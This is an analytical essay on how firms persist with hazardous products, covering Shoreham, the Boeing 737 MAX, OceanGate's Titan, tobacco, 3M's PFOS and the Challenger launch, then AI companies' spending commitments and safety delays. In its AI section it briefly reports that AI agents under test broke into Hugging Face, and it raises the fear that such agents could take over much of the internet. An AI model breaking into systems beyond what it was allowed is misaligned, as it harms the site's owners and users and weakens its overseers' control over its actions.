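Cheng and colleagues point out that the managers were not subprime borrowers, the people with poor credit whose loans did the most damage. A manager could think house prices in her own suburb were safe while knowing that the loans she was packaging were bad. Lawsuits have uncovered emails in which people in the business called securities made from such loans garbage. The home purchases are therefore stronger evidence of what managers thought about the housing market than of what they thought about their own product. The records also do not show whether any managers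 protected themselves in other ways, such as betting against housebuilders' shares.

They also do not show that working in securitisation caused the optimism. People who were confident about housing may have been more likely to join the business or stay in it. In 2000 and 2001, the managers bought extra or better homes at about the same rate as the analysts, allowing for age and existing homes, so they do not seem to have had a lasting taste for property. Their confidence may have grown with their stake in the boom, or because prices kept rising and their bonuses with them. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble. An early draft of the study, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012), reported that lawyers who specialised in property fared better with their own homes than the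 managers. These lawyers knew the market well but did not make their living from securitisation, and their better choices could reflect either judgement or luck.

The managers' belief also concerned an investment that could ruin them, since a crash threatened both their homes and their jobs. A similar test for a hazardous product would need to examine something managers do differently if they think the product is dangerous. Shareholdings would be a poor choice. Cheng and colleagues note that loyalty can influence them, and a manager who expects a harmful product to stay profitable has good reason to keep her shares. A more useful test would be whether managers who had used the sealant on their own floors had it taken up after the laboratory's report.

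## Case records of firms that stayed with a dangerous product

Four signs in a company's records help to tell sincere belief from concealment, though each can mislead. They are whether insiders expose themselves to the product, whether private and public statements agree, whether the firm paid for tests that could prove it wrong, and whether its confidence rose after it invested or was already there.

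| Sign | Suggests sincere belief | Suggests concealment | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and public statements | They agree | Memos admit what the press office denies | Cautious people stop writing things down |
| Insiders' exposure | They use the product at home | They avoid it | Users may be addicted, reckless or quieting a doubt |
| Tests that could go badly | The firm runs them and acts on the results | The firm runs them and hides the results | A refusal to test also fits self-deception |
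| Timing of confidence | Managers were confident before anyone objected | Confidence appears when the lawyers do | Safe experience can also raise confidence |

If managers were already sincerely confident in a product before they invested in it, the investment did not cause their confidence, though it may have sustained it.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced in the mid-1960s that it would build a nuclear plant at Shoreham, east of New York City. The New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996) traces how the estimated cost grew.

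| Year | Cost ($ million) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 65–75 | |
| 1967 | 124 | 1973 |
| 1969 | 217 | 1975 |
| 1973, when construction began | 560 | 1977 |
| Final | 5,600 | Completed in 1985 |

Some of the early cost increase paid for a larger plant, and about $2 billion of the final cost was interest. LILCO blamed most of the rest on stricter federal rules. State regulators attributed $1.4 billion to management mistakes and made stockholders bear it.

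Ross and Staw (1993) studied the Shoreham nuclear power plant in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* because almost all earlier research on escalation had concerned individuals. They found support for a model in which the reasons for persisting change over time. In this model, expected returns get a project started, and managers' need to justify themselves and save face sustains it after bad news. Eventually the organisation's finances, jobs and political alliances depend on the project, so it can outlast the people who began it.

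LILCO's change of leadership fits the last stage. William Catacosinos replaced Charles Pierce as chairman in 1984 and continued with the plant. He was already a director, so he may have felt some responsibility for earlier decisions. But LILCO had borrowed so much that giving up the plant might have bankrupted it, which would have given any new chairman a reason to continue.

Persistence of this kind doesn't require an error at each step. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, built a simulation that produced apparent escalation without such errors. Suppose a plant will be worth $1 billion and engineers expect to finish it for $600 million. The company spends the $600 million, and then new rules require another $600 million of work. The company continues because finishing would still gain it $400 million. If the same thing happens again, it will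 have paid $1.8 billion for a plant worth $1 billion, although every decision was sensible given the forecast. Trusting the forecasts looks less sensible. LILCO's estimate had already risen more than sevenfold by 1973, and an unbiased manager would have expected it to rise again.

In 1983 Suffolk County, where the plant stood, withdrew from evacuation planning, and that March LILCO (1983) filed a brief opposing the county's attempt to end the licensing proceedings. In 1985 LILCO ran the reactor at up to 5% of its capacity, which contaminated the plant and made it more expensive to abandon. Its officials later explained that they had expected a full licence and thought delay would only add to the cost. Federal regulators granted the licence in April 1989, but by then LILCO had agreed with the state never to operate the plant.

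Shoreham is better evidence about spending than about beliefs in safety. People interviewed for News 12's *Power of the People* recall that nuclear power seemed safe and dependable when LILCO chose it, so the company probably believed this before it invested. LILCO also ran tests that the plant could fail, and the backup diesel generators failed one in 1983. The plant never ran commercially, so nobody learned whether the company or its critics had judged the danger correctly. The harm to outsiders was mostly financial. Customers became responsible for $4.2 billion of the cost, and the average household paid $424 towards it in 1994.

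### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

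The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report's most important evidence comes from Boeing's own documents.

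Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if its pilots needed that training. The minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013 record a warning that if staff emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact." Staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. That year managers also rejected an additional airspeed indicator, partly because it might have led to a simulator training requirement.

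The commitment on training clearly affected how Boeing described MCAS, but it is harder to tell whether it affected what people believed about safety. Nobody in the quoted minutes calls MCAS dangerous, and an engineer who thought it harmless would also have wanted to avoid extra paperwork. Boeing also had an innocent reason to assume that pilots would respond quickly to a malfunction, since federal guidance was based on a response within four seconds.

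In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Four Boeing employees authorised to represent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about this, but the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Colleagues may have dismissed one slow response as untypical, or found it unwelcome because of what it would mean for training, but the documents don't show which.

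Honest underestimation of the risk is more plausible here than with a slow poison, because the crashes were so expensive for Boeing. Its direct losses from them and the grounding were roughly $20 billion, while the promise to Southwest would have cost it $200 million on an order of 200 planes. If simulator training could have prevented the disaster, paying that amount would have made sense to anyone who thought the chance of disaster was above 1%. This leaves out sales that Boeing might have lost to Airbus, which were probably the bigger worry, but a company that sells airliners still has strong reasons to avoid crashes. Individual managers had other incentives. Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

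Some of the people involved knew too little about MCAS to deceive anyone about it. According to the committee's staff, Teal approved it without fully understanding it. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. After later seeing MCAS misbehave in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

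In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory, emailed the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane. He was worried about production defects rather than MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the later 737 MAX crashes. The email therefore shows that safety concerns reached a senior manager, but not that anyone foresaw the crashes.

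The clearest example of persisting after a warning came between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA.

### OceanGate's Titan

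OceanGate charged passengers up to $250,000 to visit the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded and killed all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive, who had designed it and was piloting it. U.S. Coast Guard investigators concluded that the deaths were preventable (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025).

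Deliso (2025) reports in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* that investigators singled out Rush as a major reason for the disaster and that he had ignored repeated warnings. His private statements matched his public ones. In 2018 he told a critic that diving in the vessel was "one of the safest things I will ever do". That statement and his repeated dives are stronger evidence of sincere belief than anything in the Boeing record.

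Rush's willingness to dive isn't conclusive evidence that he believed the trip was safe, because people knowingly risk their lives for adventure. Someone might accept a 1% chance of death for himself and still mislead his passengers by calling the trip safe. Rush may also have been diving partly to quiet his own doubt.

OceanGate did little to find out whether Rush was right about the hull. Nobody certified it, and the company did not investigate structural anomalies from earlier dives, as PortNews reported. Storing the hull outdoors in the off-season had probably weakened it too. The BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report* describes a "toxic" workplace culture, and OceanGate had dismissed its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, in 2018 after he criticised the hull. Rush could therefore have sincerely believed the hull was safe and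 protected that belief by avoiding evidence against it.

Titan's earlier dives were weaker evidence of its safety than Stockton Rush, the head of OceanGate, may have thought. The submersible made about a dozen dives to the depth of the Titanic in 2021 and 2022. A vessel with a one in 20 chance of imploding on each dive would have a 54% chance of surviving twelve dives. Carbon fibre can also weaken under repeated pressure, so a safe tenth dive is weak evidence that the fiftieth will be safe.

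There is no good evidence that investment created Rush's confidence. He complained in a 2019 magazine interview that regulation had made the submersible industry "obscenely safe" and held back innovation. He had already spent years on the project by then. But someone with conventional views about safety would probably not have started it, so selection explains his confidence at least as well as dissonance does.

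### Cigarette makers

Cigarette companies' public statements differed widely from their private ones. Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research in early 1953 and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In December, Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that painting cigarette tar on mice gave many of them tumours. The heads of the main American companies met that month to plan a response. In January 1954 they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, saying that they believed their products were not injurious to health and promising to support research.

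Other insiders did not share this confidence. The companies' public relations firm recorded one industry research director saying how wonderful it would be if his company were first with a cancer-free cigarette. In 1958 three British tobacco scientists visited laboratories and industry representatives in the United States. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking causes lung cancer, in the sense that it is an indispensable link in the chain of events leading to the disease.

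Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1963 that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Yet in April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

Some tobacco company employees might never have heard what their colleagues knew about the dangers of smoking. In 1970, Reynolds closed a laboratory that was studying the effects of smoke on animals and dismissed its scientists. At Philip Morris, Victor DeNoble found that rats would work for doses of nicotine. He told Congress that the company had stopped him from publishing and closed his laboratory in 1984. *The Cigarette Papers* (1996), by Stanton Glantz and colleagues, describes a Brown & Williamson lawyer's plan in 1985 to remove biological research from the company's files as "deadwood" and ship it abroad. A marketing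 manager who relied on the information that remained could have sincerely believed that the case against smoking was unproven.

Even some chief executives may have believed the industry's denials. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard told a 1994 congressional hearing that he did not believe smoking caused cancer, and agreed that this set him apart from the scientific community. His family's company had bought Lorillard in 1968, long after the industry first denied the danger, so he was not defending his own decision. But he had a large stake in the business, and lawsuits gave him a strong reason not to admit the danger.

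Many tobacco executives smoked, but this is weak evidence that they believed smoking was safe. Many doctors who accepted the evidence of harm also smoked, because cigarettes are addictive. The companies' spending on research is also ambiguous evidence of what they believed. They funded outside scientists for decades, partly so that they could describe the question as open. They also ran their own studies that could have proved them wrong, then hid or stopped some of them.

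In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the main cigarette companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. By then they had agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Her ruling and the companies' internal documents establish that the companies concealed the dangers, but not what every executive believed. Executives who knew of the dangers might still have reduced their discomfort by telling themselves that smokers made their own choice.

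### 3M's fluorochemicals

3M made PFOS, a persistent chemical related to the PFOA that DuPont used for Teflon, and sold products based on such chemicals, including Scotchgard. In 1975 two university scientists, Warren Guy and Donald Taves, called the company to report that they had found a fluorine compound in blood from the general public. An internal note of the call records that 3M's staff "plead ignorance". Company chemists soon concluded that the compound was probably PFOS. In 1978, 3M had to end a study of PFOS in monkeys early because the animals were dying.

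The public did not learn the results of 3M's tests, although paying for tests that could produce unfavorable results looks like a sign of good faith. Minnesota's attorney general released many of the records in 2018, when the state settled a lawsuit against the company for $850 million. Richard Purdy, an environmental specialist at 3M, had resigned in 1999 with a letter in which he called PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB", a class of toxic industrial chemicals that the United States had banned. He also wrote that the company had told staff not to put their thoughts about the subject in writing because of how they might look in court.

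Sharon Lerner's 2024 investigation for ProPublica and *The New Yorker* describes how this silence affected another employee, the chemist Kris Hansen. In 1997 a manager, Jim Johnson, asked her to test human blood for fluorochemicals. She found PFOS in samples from blood banks, although the donors had not worked at 3M. Colleagues suggested her equipment was at fault, so she spent months checking it. She then found that old samples, taken from military recruits before the products were in wide use, contained no PFOS.

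Hansen did not know that 3M chemists had identified PFOS in the public's blood more than twenty years earlier, though Johnson told Lerner that he had known. The company's medical staff assured Hansen that the amounts were harmless, and she sincerely believed this for years while she kept working there. She had no need to deceive herself, because her colleagues had withheld the evidence and reassured her.

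It is less clear what those colleagues believed. They knew that PFOS was in people's blood and that large doses killed animals, but not how much harm small amounts did to people. 3M's studies of its workers, who had far more PFOS in their blood than the public, had not found a clear pattern of disease. A company doctor could have hidden the chemical's spread while honestly doubting that it was making anyone ill, and could also have used that doubt to feel better about hiding it.

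3M announced in May 2000 that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals, which brought in about $320 million a year, or 2% of its sales. It still maintained that the chemicals were not harmful at the levels found in people. In 2006 it paid $1.5 million to settle federal charges that included failing to report information about risks, and in 2023 it agreed to pay at least $10.3 billion to American water suppliers. Unlike LILCO, 3M had so much other business that it could have afforded to stop much earlier. Fear of liability is a likelier explanation for its silence than attachment to the original investment.

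### The justifications that industries used

In *Moral disengagement in the corporate world*, White, Bandura and Bero (2009) looked for patterns across several harmful industries, including tobacco, lead and vinyl chloride. They coded internal documents and public statements about research for moral disengagement, thinking about harmful conduct in ways that prevent self-reproach. People can do this by giving the activity a worthy purpose, describing it in harmless-sounding language, passing responsibility to others, comparing it favourably with something worse, disputing the harm, or blaming critics and victims.

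Of the firms' responses, only disputing or minimising the harm involves a claim about risk, and the same is true of the ways of reducing dissonance. A lawyer may make that claim without believing it.

The internal documents are more useful than the public statements because people had less reason to pretend in front of colleagues. Even so, the documents may not be fully candid. A scientist who wants to keep his job may repeat the company's arguments in a memo, and anyone who expects a lawsuit may write with a jury in mind.

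Bandura's theory also differs from dissonance theory in holding that the justifications can remove self-reproach before a person acts, so the person may never feel the conflict that dissonance theory requires. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether managers began making excuses before or after they learned of the harm. Coding documents from companies that promptly withdrew their products would also help. If those managers used the same excuses until the day they stopped, the excuses would do little to explain why other companies kept selling theirs.

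### Failing to see a danger without wanting to

Both theories assume that people have a motive to think well of what they are doing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that an organisation can come to accept a serious danger through ordinary technical work. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing seven people, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. Vaughan had expected to find that managers broke the rules under pressure to launch, but she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules.

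Engineers first found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any erosion, so they investigated. The worst damage was 0.053 inches deep, and tests indicated that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches. They judged the risk acceptable and recorded their reasons. When later flights brought more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted and gradually raised the limit. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

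On the night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them, partly because the data linking cold to damage looked weak by the usual standards. This account does not depend on anyone protecting a past decision. It predicts that a newcomer who learned the same procedures would accept the same risk, whereas self-justification predicts that a newcomer would be more willing to object.

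Vaughan's account of NASA fits Boeing better than OceanGate. Boeing's engineers used an established assumption about how quickly pilots react, and a new colleague would probably have used it too. OceanGate did not investigate its anomalies, so it skipped the analysis that made NASA's engineers confident. Even at NASA, motives may have mattered. Its engineers kept relaxing a limit and never tightened it while NASA had a launch schedule to meet, and Vaughan herself saw that pressure as part of the culture that shaped their judgement.

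Dennis Gioia gave a similar account of his own work in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992). Gioia coordinated safety recalls at Ford from 1973 to 1975, while the company was selling the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He received early reports of such fires and saw a burnt-out Pinto. He and his colleagues voted against a recall. Ford eventually recalled about 1.5 million cars in 1978.

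Gioia explains that he was following a script, a learned routine for handling a familiar situation. He oversaw about 100 recall campaigns at once and couldn't treat each report as a crisis. He routinely looked for a part that failed often and a cause that engineers could trace. The Pinto reports showed neither at first. Federal investigators later counted 27 deaths in rear-impact fires between 1970 and 1977, or about four a year among some two million cars, which a coordinator looking for frequent failures could easily miss.

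Dennis Gioia, Ford's former recall coordinator, writes that he believed before and after his time at the company that it was obliged to recall the Pinto, but saw no strong obligation while he worked there. He drove a Pinto himself at the time, which supports his claim that he did not recognise the danger. He therefore had no conflicting thoughts to reconcile, and the remedy would be a different routine for reviewing failures, such as giving a few gruesome ones as much attention as many minor ones.

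Gioia was remembering these events nearly two decades later and had an obvious interest in appearing inattentive rather than callous, so his account could itself be a way to reduce dissonance. It also covers only the recall office, not the people who designed the car and knew from crash tests that the tank could leak. But it describes what happened to early warnings in more detail than most company records do, and attributing his decision to self-justification would require evidence that he had something to justify.

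### Hindsight and the choice of cases

All of these records are easier to interpret now than when they were written. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who had read how a historical event turned out thought that outcome had been more likely than did people who had not read it. Someone who knows about the two crashes will immediately notice the ten-second simulator test, but in 2012 it was one result in a large programme, and investigators have never taken an interest in most of the others. The New York State Comptroller acknowledged the same difficulty with Shoreham, observing that judging LILCO's decisions fairly requires understanding the context in which it made them.

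Researchers also choose cases because they ended badly. Suppose 1,000 companies receive an uncertain warning about a product and keep selling it, and 50 of the products cause a disaster. Managers wrote dismissive memos at 45 of those 50 companies and at 570 of the other 950. A researcher who studies only the disasters will find such memos in 90% of them and may conclude that dismissiveness is a sign of danger. But only 45 of the 615 companies with dismissive memos had a disaster, or about 7%, compared with 5% of all the companies, so the memos barely help predict which products will hurt people.

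Lawsuits make the selection bias in these records worse. Most of the tobacco and 3M documents are public because lawyers demanded them, and the lawyers who publicised them were looking for proof of guilt. They had little reason to draw attention to a memo in which a scientist sincerely explained why he thought a chemical was safe. The bias can also run the other way, because a company that destroyed its worst records may now look more honest than one that kept them.

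Firms that stopped in time are harder to find. Procter & Gamble spent years developing a tampon called Rely. In September 1980 a federal study linked it to toxic shock syndrome, a sometimes fatal illness, and the company withdrew it within days, writing off about $75 million. Its managers had invested money and pride in the product, so such investment does not always prevent a company from stopping. But Rely was a small part of a very large business, the illness appeared quickly, and regulators were close to acting, and one case is not enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

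A better sample would start with warnings instead of disasters. Researchers could take every product that a regulator questioned in a given year and compare the firms that withdrew theirs with those that did not, including firms whose products turned out to be harmless. They would need internal records from all of these firms, but companies that have hurt nobody rarely have to disclose theirs.

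## Whether the explanation fits AI companies' spending commitments

If researchers selected firms by the warnings they received instead of the disasters they had, the sample would include today's AI companies. These companies have received many warnings about their products, some from their own staff. Nobody yet knows whether a disaster will follow, so hindsight cannot distort the comparison.

AI companies have also promised to spend far more than LILCO or DuPont ever did. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, told American securities regulators it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the previous quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

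### Money spent, money owed and money still avoidable

Most of the $895.4 billion is neither spent nor due yet. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), about $69.8 billion falls due in the year from October 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Some of the payments also bind the company more firmly than others.

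| | Amount | If the company changed course |
|---|---|---|
| Operating expenses, April to September 2026 | $28.1 billion | Gone, apart from what the resulting models and know-how are worth |
| Commitments without special conditions | $681.6 billion | Owed, with some contractual exceptions |
| Commitments with exit rights or unmet conditions | $213.8 billion | Some may lapse or end early |
| Estimated further payments at no fixed price | $150–175 billion | Depend on what suppliers deliver and on what terms |

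Only the operating expenses are sunk, so a sunk-cost effect in the strict sense can apply only to them and to earlier spending of the same kind. Customers paid for most of this spending. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October version of the filing, that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

Self-justification can also apply to money that a company has promised but not yet paid, because people may want to defend a contract as soon as they have signed it. But the experiments on sunk costs used money that participants had already paid, or imagined having paid, so they do not show whether an unpaid promise has the same effect.

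A spending commitment can also keep a company on its course without any bias, as the debt did for the sealant company. Anthropic's committed payments through the end of 2030 average about $26 billion a quarter, one and a half times its revenue in the latest quarter. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in the filing that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasises the mismatch between these obligations and customers who can leave at any time.

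These contracts can also encourage training without anyone making a mistake, which is easy to confuse with a sunk-cost effect. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion, with few exceptions, whether or not it uses the computers. Suppose a training run needs $2 billion of computing and would earn the company $1.5 billion. A company that paid by the hour would not start it, but one that has to pay anyway, and would otherwise leave the machines idle, would gain $1.5 billion by going ahead. If it could rent the machines to someone else for $1.6 billion, it would again do better not to train. So the harder the capacity is to resell, the more the contracts encourage training.

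Some contracts cost much less to leave than to complete. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which comes to $37.5 billion from December 2026 onwards. But either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave for about $3.75 billion. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion more, but a company that wanted to do less of the work, rather than continue it elsewhere, would not have to pay that.

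In other arrangements, the sunk money would come from outside the AI company. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the public filing, describes a reported plan in which lenders would provide about $36 billion for a separate company to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders would then have the most to lose if demand for the chips fell.

People use the word "commitment" loosely when they describe AI spending. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030. The periods differ, but the yearly average fell from about $175 billion to about $120 billion, so at least some of the larger total was a plan that the company could still change.

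Unlike Anthropic, which rents most of its capacity, the large cloud companies own buildings and chips. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion that year, and Google's parent, Alphabet, $175 billion to $185 billion. Radar Digital also reported that Meta sought up to $95 billion from a share offering in October to finance AI. Once a data centre is running, its owner cannot get the construction money back, though it can rent the building to someone else. These companies therefore have more sunk costs that could influence their decisions than Anthropic does. Adding all the totals would count some money twice, because Anthropic's payments to Google help pay for Google's data centres.

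### What AI companies share with the firms studied so far

The people who made Anthropic's original decisions still run it. Dario Amodei is chief executive, his sister Daniela is president, and a company owned by them and their five co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Guenzel found that a chance rise in the price of an acquisition had less effect on divestiture after the responsible chief executive left. If AI companies are similar, a new chief executive could weaken the effect of past spending on Anthropic's decisions, but the company has not yet had one.

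A possible substitute is a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its board. People who did not make the original bets could therefore, in principle, overrule those who did. Mowshowitz doubts the trust would work this way, because he reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it, and thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

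The founders have also defended their decision in writing. Staw's students did this too, but the participants in a failed replication did not. Amodei has published several long essays explaining why it made sense to found the company. If writing a justification makes people more committed to a decision, he should be more committed to his. But he also commits himself to caution in those essays, so a wish to look consistent could lead him either to stand by the decision or to be more cautious.

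The evidence of danger is open to interpretation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the damage was small, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He mentioned and rejected two excuses that someone protecting a belief in the safety of AI could easily have made, that the incident was minor and that one careless company was to blame. The incident was less awkward for him to take seriously because it involved a competitor, but he added that milder ones had happened at Anthropic.

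Outsiders would bear most of the harm from a cyberattack, as they do from the sealant. But the worst outcomes that AI researchers worry about would harm everyone, including the founders and their families. In this respect AI companies are more like OceanGate, whose chief executive died in his own submersible, than like cigarette makers.

In Bénabou's model of groupthink, denial spreads when people who carry on despite a danger make the truth harder to bear for colleagues who face it. An employee who thinks the whole industry is heading for disaster, and cannot stop it alone, is in that position. The model therefore gives more reason to expect denial to spread in an AI race than at a sealant company whose victims cannot sue.

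However, many employees do not seem to be in denial. In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a "real risk" that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories have careers in AI, and many presumably own shares in their employers. But their signatures are not evidence of what other colleagues believe, and signing required little sacrifice. The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI research. Mowshowitz, who endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that it was about preparing for the future, not slowing down now.

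### Leaders who describe the danger themselves

The comparison is also weaker because escalation in the strict sense requires a failing investment, and it is hard to call Anthropic's failing when its revenue has grown twelvefold in a year. There are signs of strain, since quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it bought expensive computing at short notice. For now, Anthropic is closer to a firm whose hazardous product is profitable. If customers left while the payments continued, it would start to resemble LILCO, and research on losing investments would apply to it directly.

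Loss of control, the harm that people fear most, also has not happened. AI systems have already hurt some people, but no finding about loss of control is comparable to the laboratory's report of scarred lungs. Festinger's theory implies that denial is easiest when the evidence is weak. Leaders of AI companies can therefore easily deny the danger, so it is more informative when they do not.

Several AI companies' leaders describe the hazard openly. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to gain almost unimaginable power and might lack the maturity to use it. When he called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed by that evening, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had spoken against the idea two days earlier, and Parekh sided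 with him. Nvidia profits from the spending, but so do the companies whose leaders agreed, so a financial stake does not seem to determine what people say.

Talking about danger can be good for business, since it implies that the product is powerful. Amodei mentions that people have accused his company of hype. He may also tell investors something different from what he tells the public. Mowshowitz found that the securities filing mentioned threats to human survival only briefly, and judged that it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A cigarette company would have done the opposite of Amodei, reassuring the public while its staff discussed the hazard privately. The essays and the filing are both public, though, so comparing them cannot settle what the founders believe.

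People can also accept a general danger and exempt themselves from it. The Australian smokers in an earlier study thought their own risk of lung cancer was lower than the average smoker's. An executive might likewise say that AI could be catastrophic while underestimating how much her own company adds to the risk. Her belief about her company is what would let her continue with a clear conscience, so it is a better place to look for bias than her statements about AI in general.

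Amodei (2026) makes claims of both kinds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November. He describes the risks as serious but thinks the right choices can make them "very small". He also argues that a company like his can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

### "Others would build it less safely"

This last argument is an added justification rather than a denial. In its simplest version, less careful companies would build the same thing if a careful one stopped. Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. He also thinks a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers.

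A justification such as "four hundred families live off this plant" eases a manager's dissonance without changing their estimate of the danger. The argument about less careful rivals is different because it includes an estimate of how much riskier the world would be without the company. A biased person could get that estimate wrong while being accurate about everything else.

Whether a careful AI company makes the world safer depends partly on how much risk it adds by speeding up competition. In an invented scenario, very powerful AI would arrive in eight years without the company, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The company's example lowers the chance to 15%, but the extra competition brings the date forward by two years. If each lost year of safety research adds 2 percentage points, the chance is 19%, slightly lower than without the company, but if each adds 3 points, the chance rises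 to 21%. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence but "also accelerates the field".

Nobody can measure these quantities well, so a founder who wanted to think well of the company could settle on 2, and a critic who disliked it could settle on 3, without either of them ignoring any fact.

The justification may also be true. Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he still accepts that if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States should resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland's position shows that people can find some version of the argument convincing without having an AI company to defend.

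The strength of a company's argument for continuing depends on which version it uses. "Someone would build it anyway" could be true for every company at once, but only one company can be the most careful. If four companies each continue because they think the other three are more reckless, at least three of them are wrong.

The timing does not suggest that large contracts created Amodei's view. By his account, he was working on AI risks in 2016 and decided that the danger depended on how people built AI before he helped found Anthropic, though he wrote this a decade later and may have tidied it up. Someone who thought that nobody could build powerful AI safely would hardly have started a company to build it, so selection explains the founders' confidence, like Stockton Rush's, as well as dissonance does.

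### What the companies have done

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety-related projects. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models.

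According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said it would last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in his group's model, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

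Both could be right, since they measure different things. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, so the delay may be a real sacrifice for the company. But it may give the world very little extra time, because the company's other research continues in the meantime, as does everyone else's, and the industry as a whole hardly slows down. The estimate also leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves during the delay, whose stated purpose was better security.

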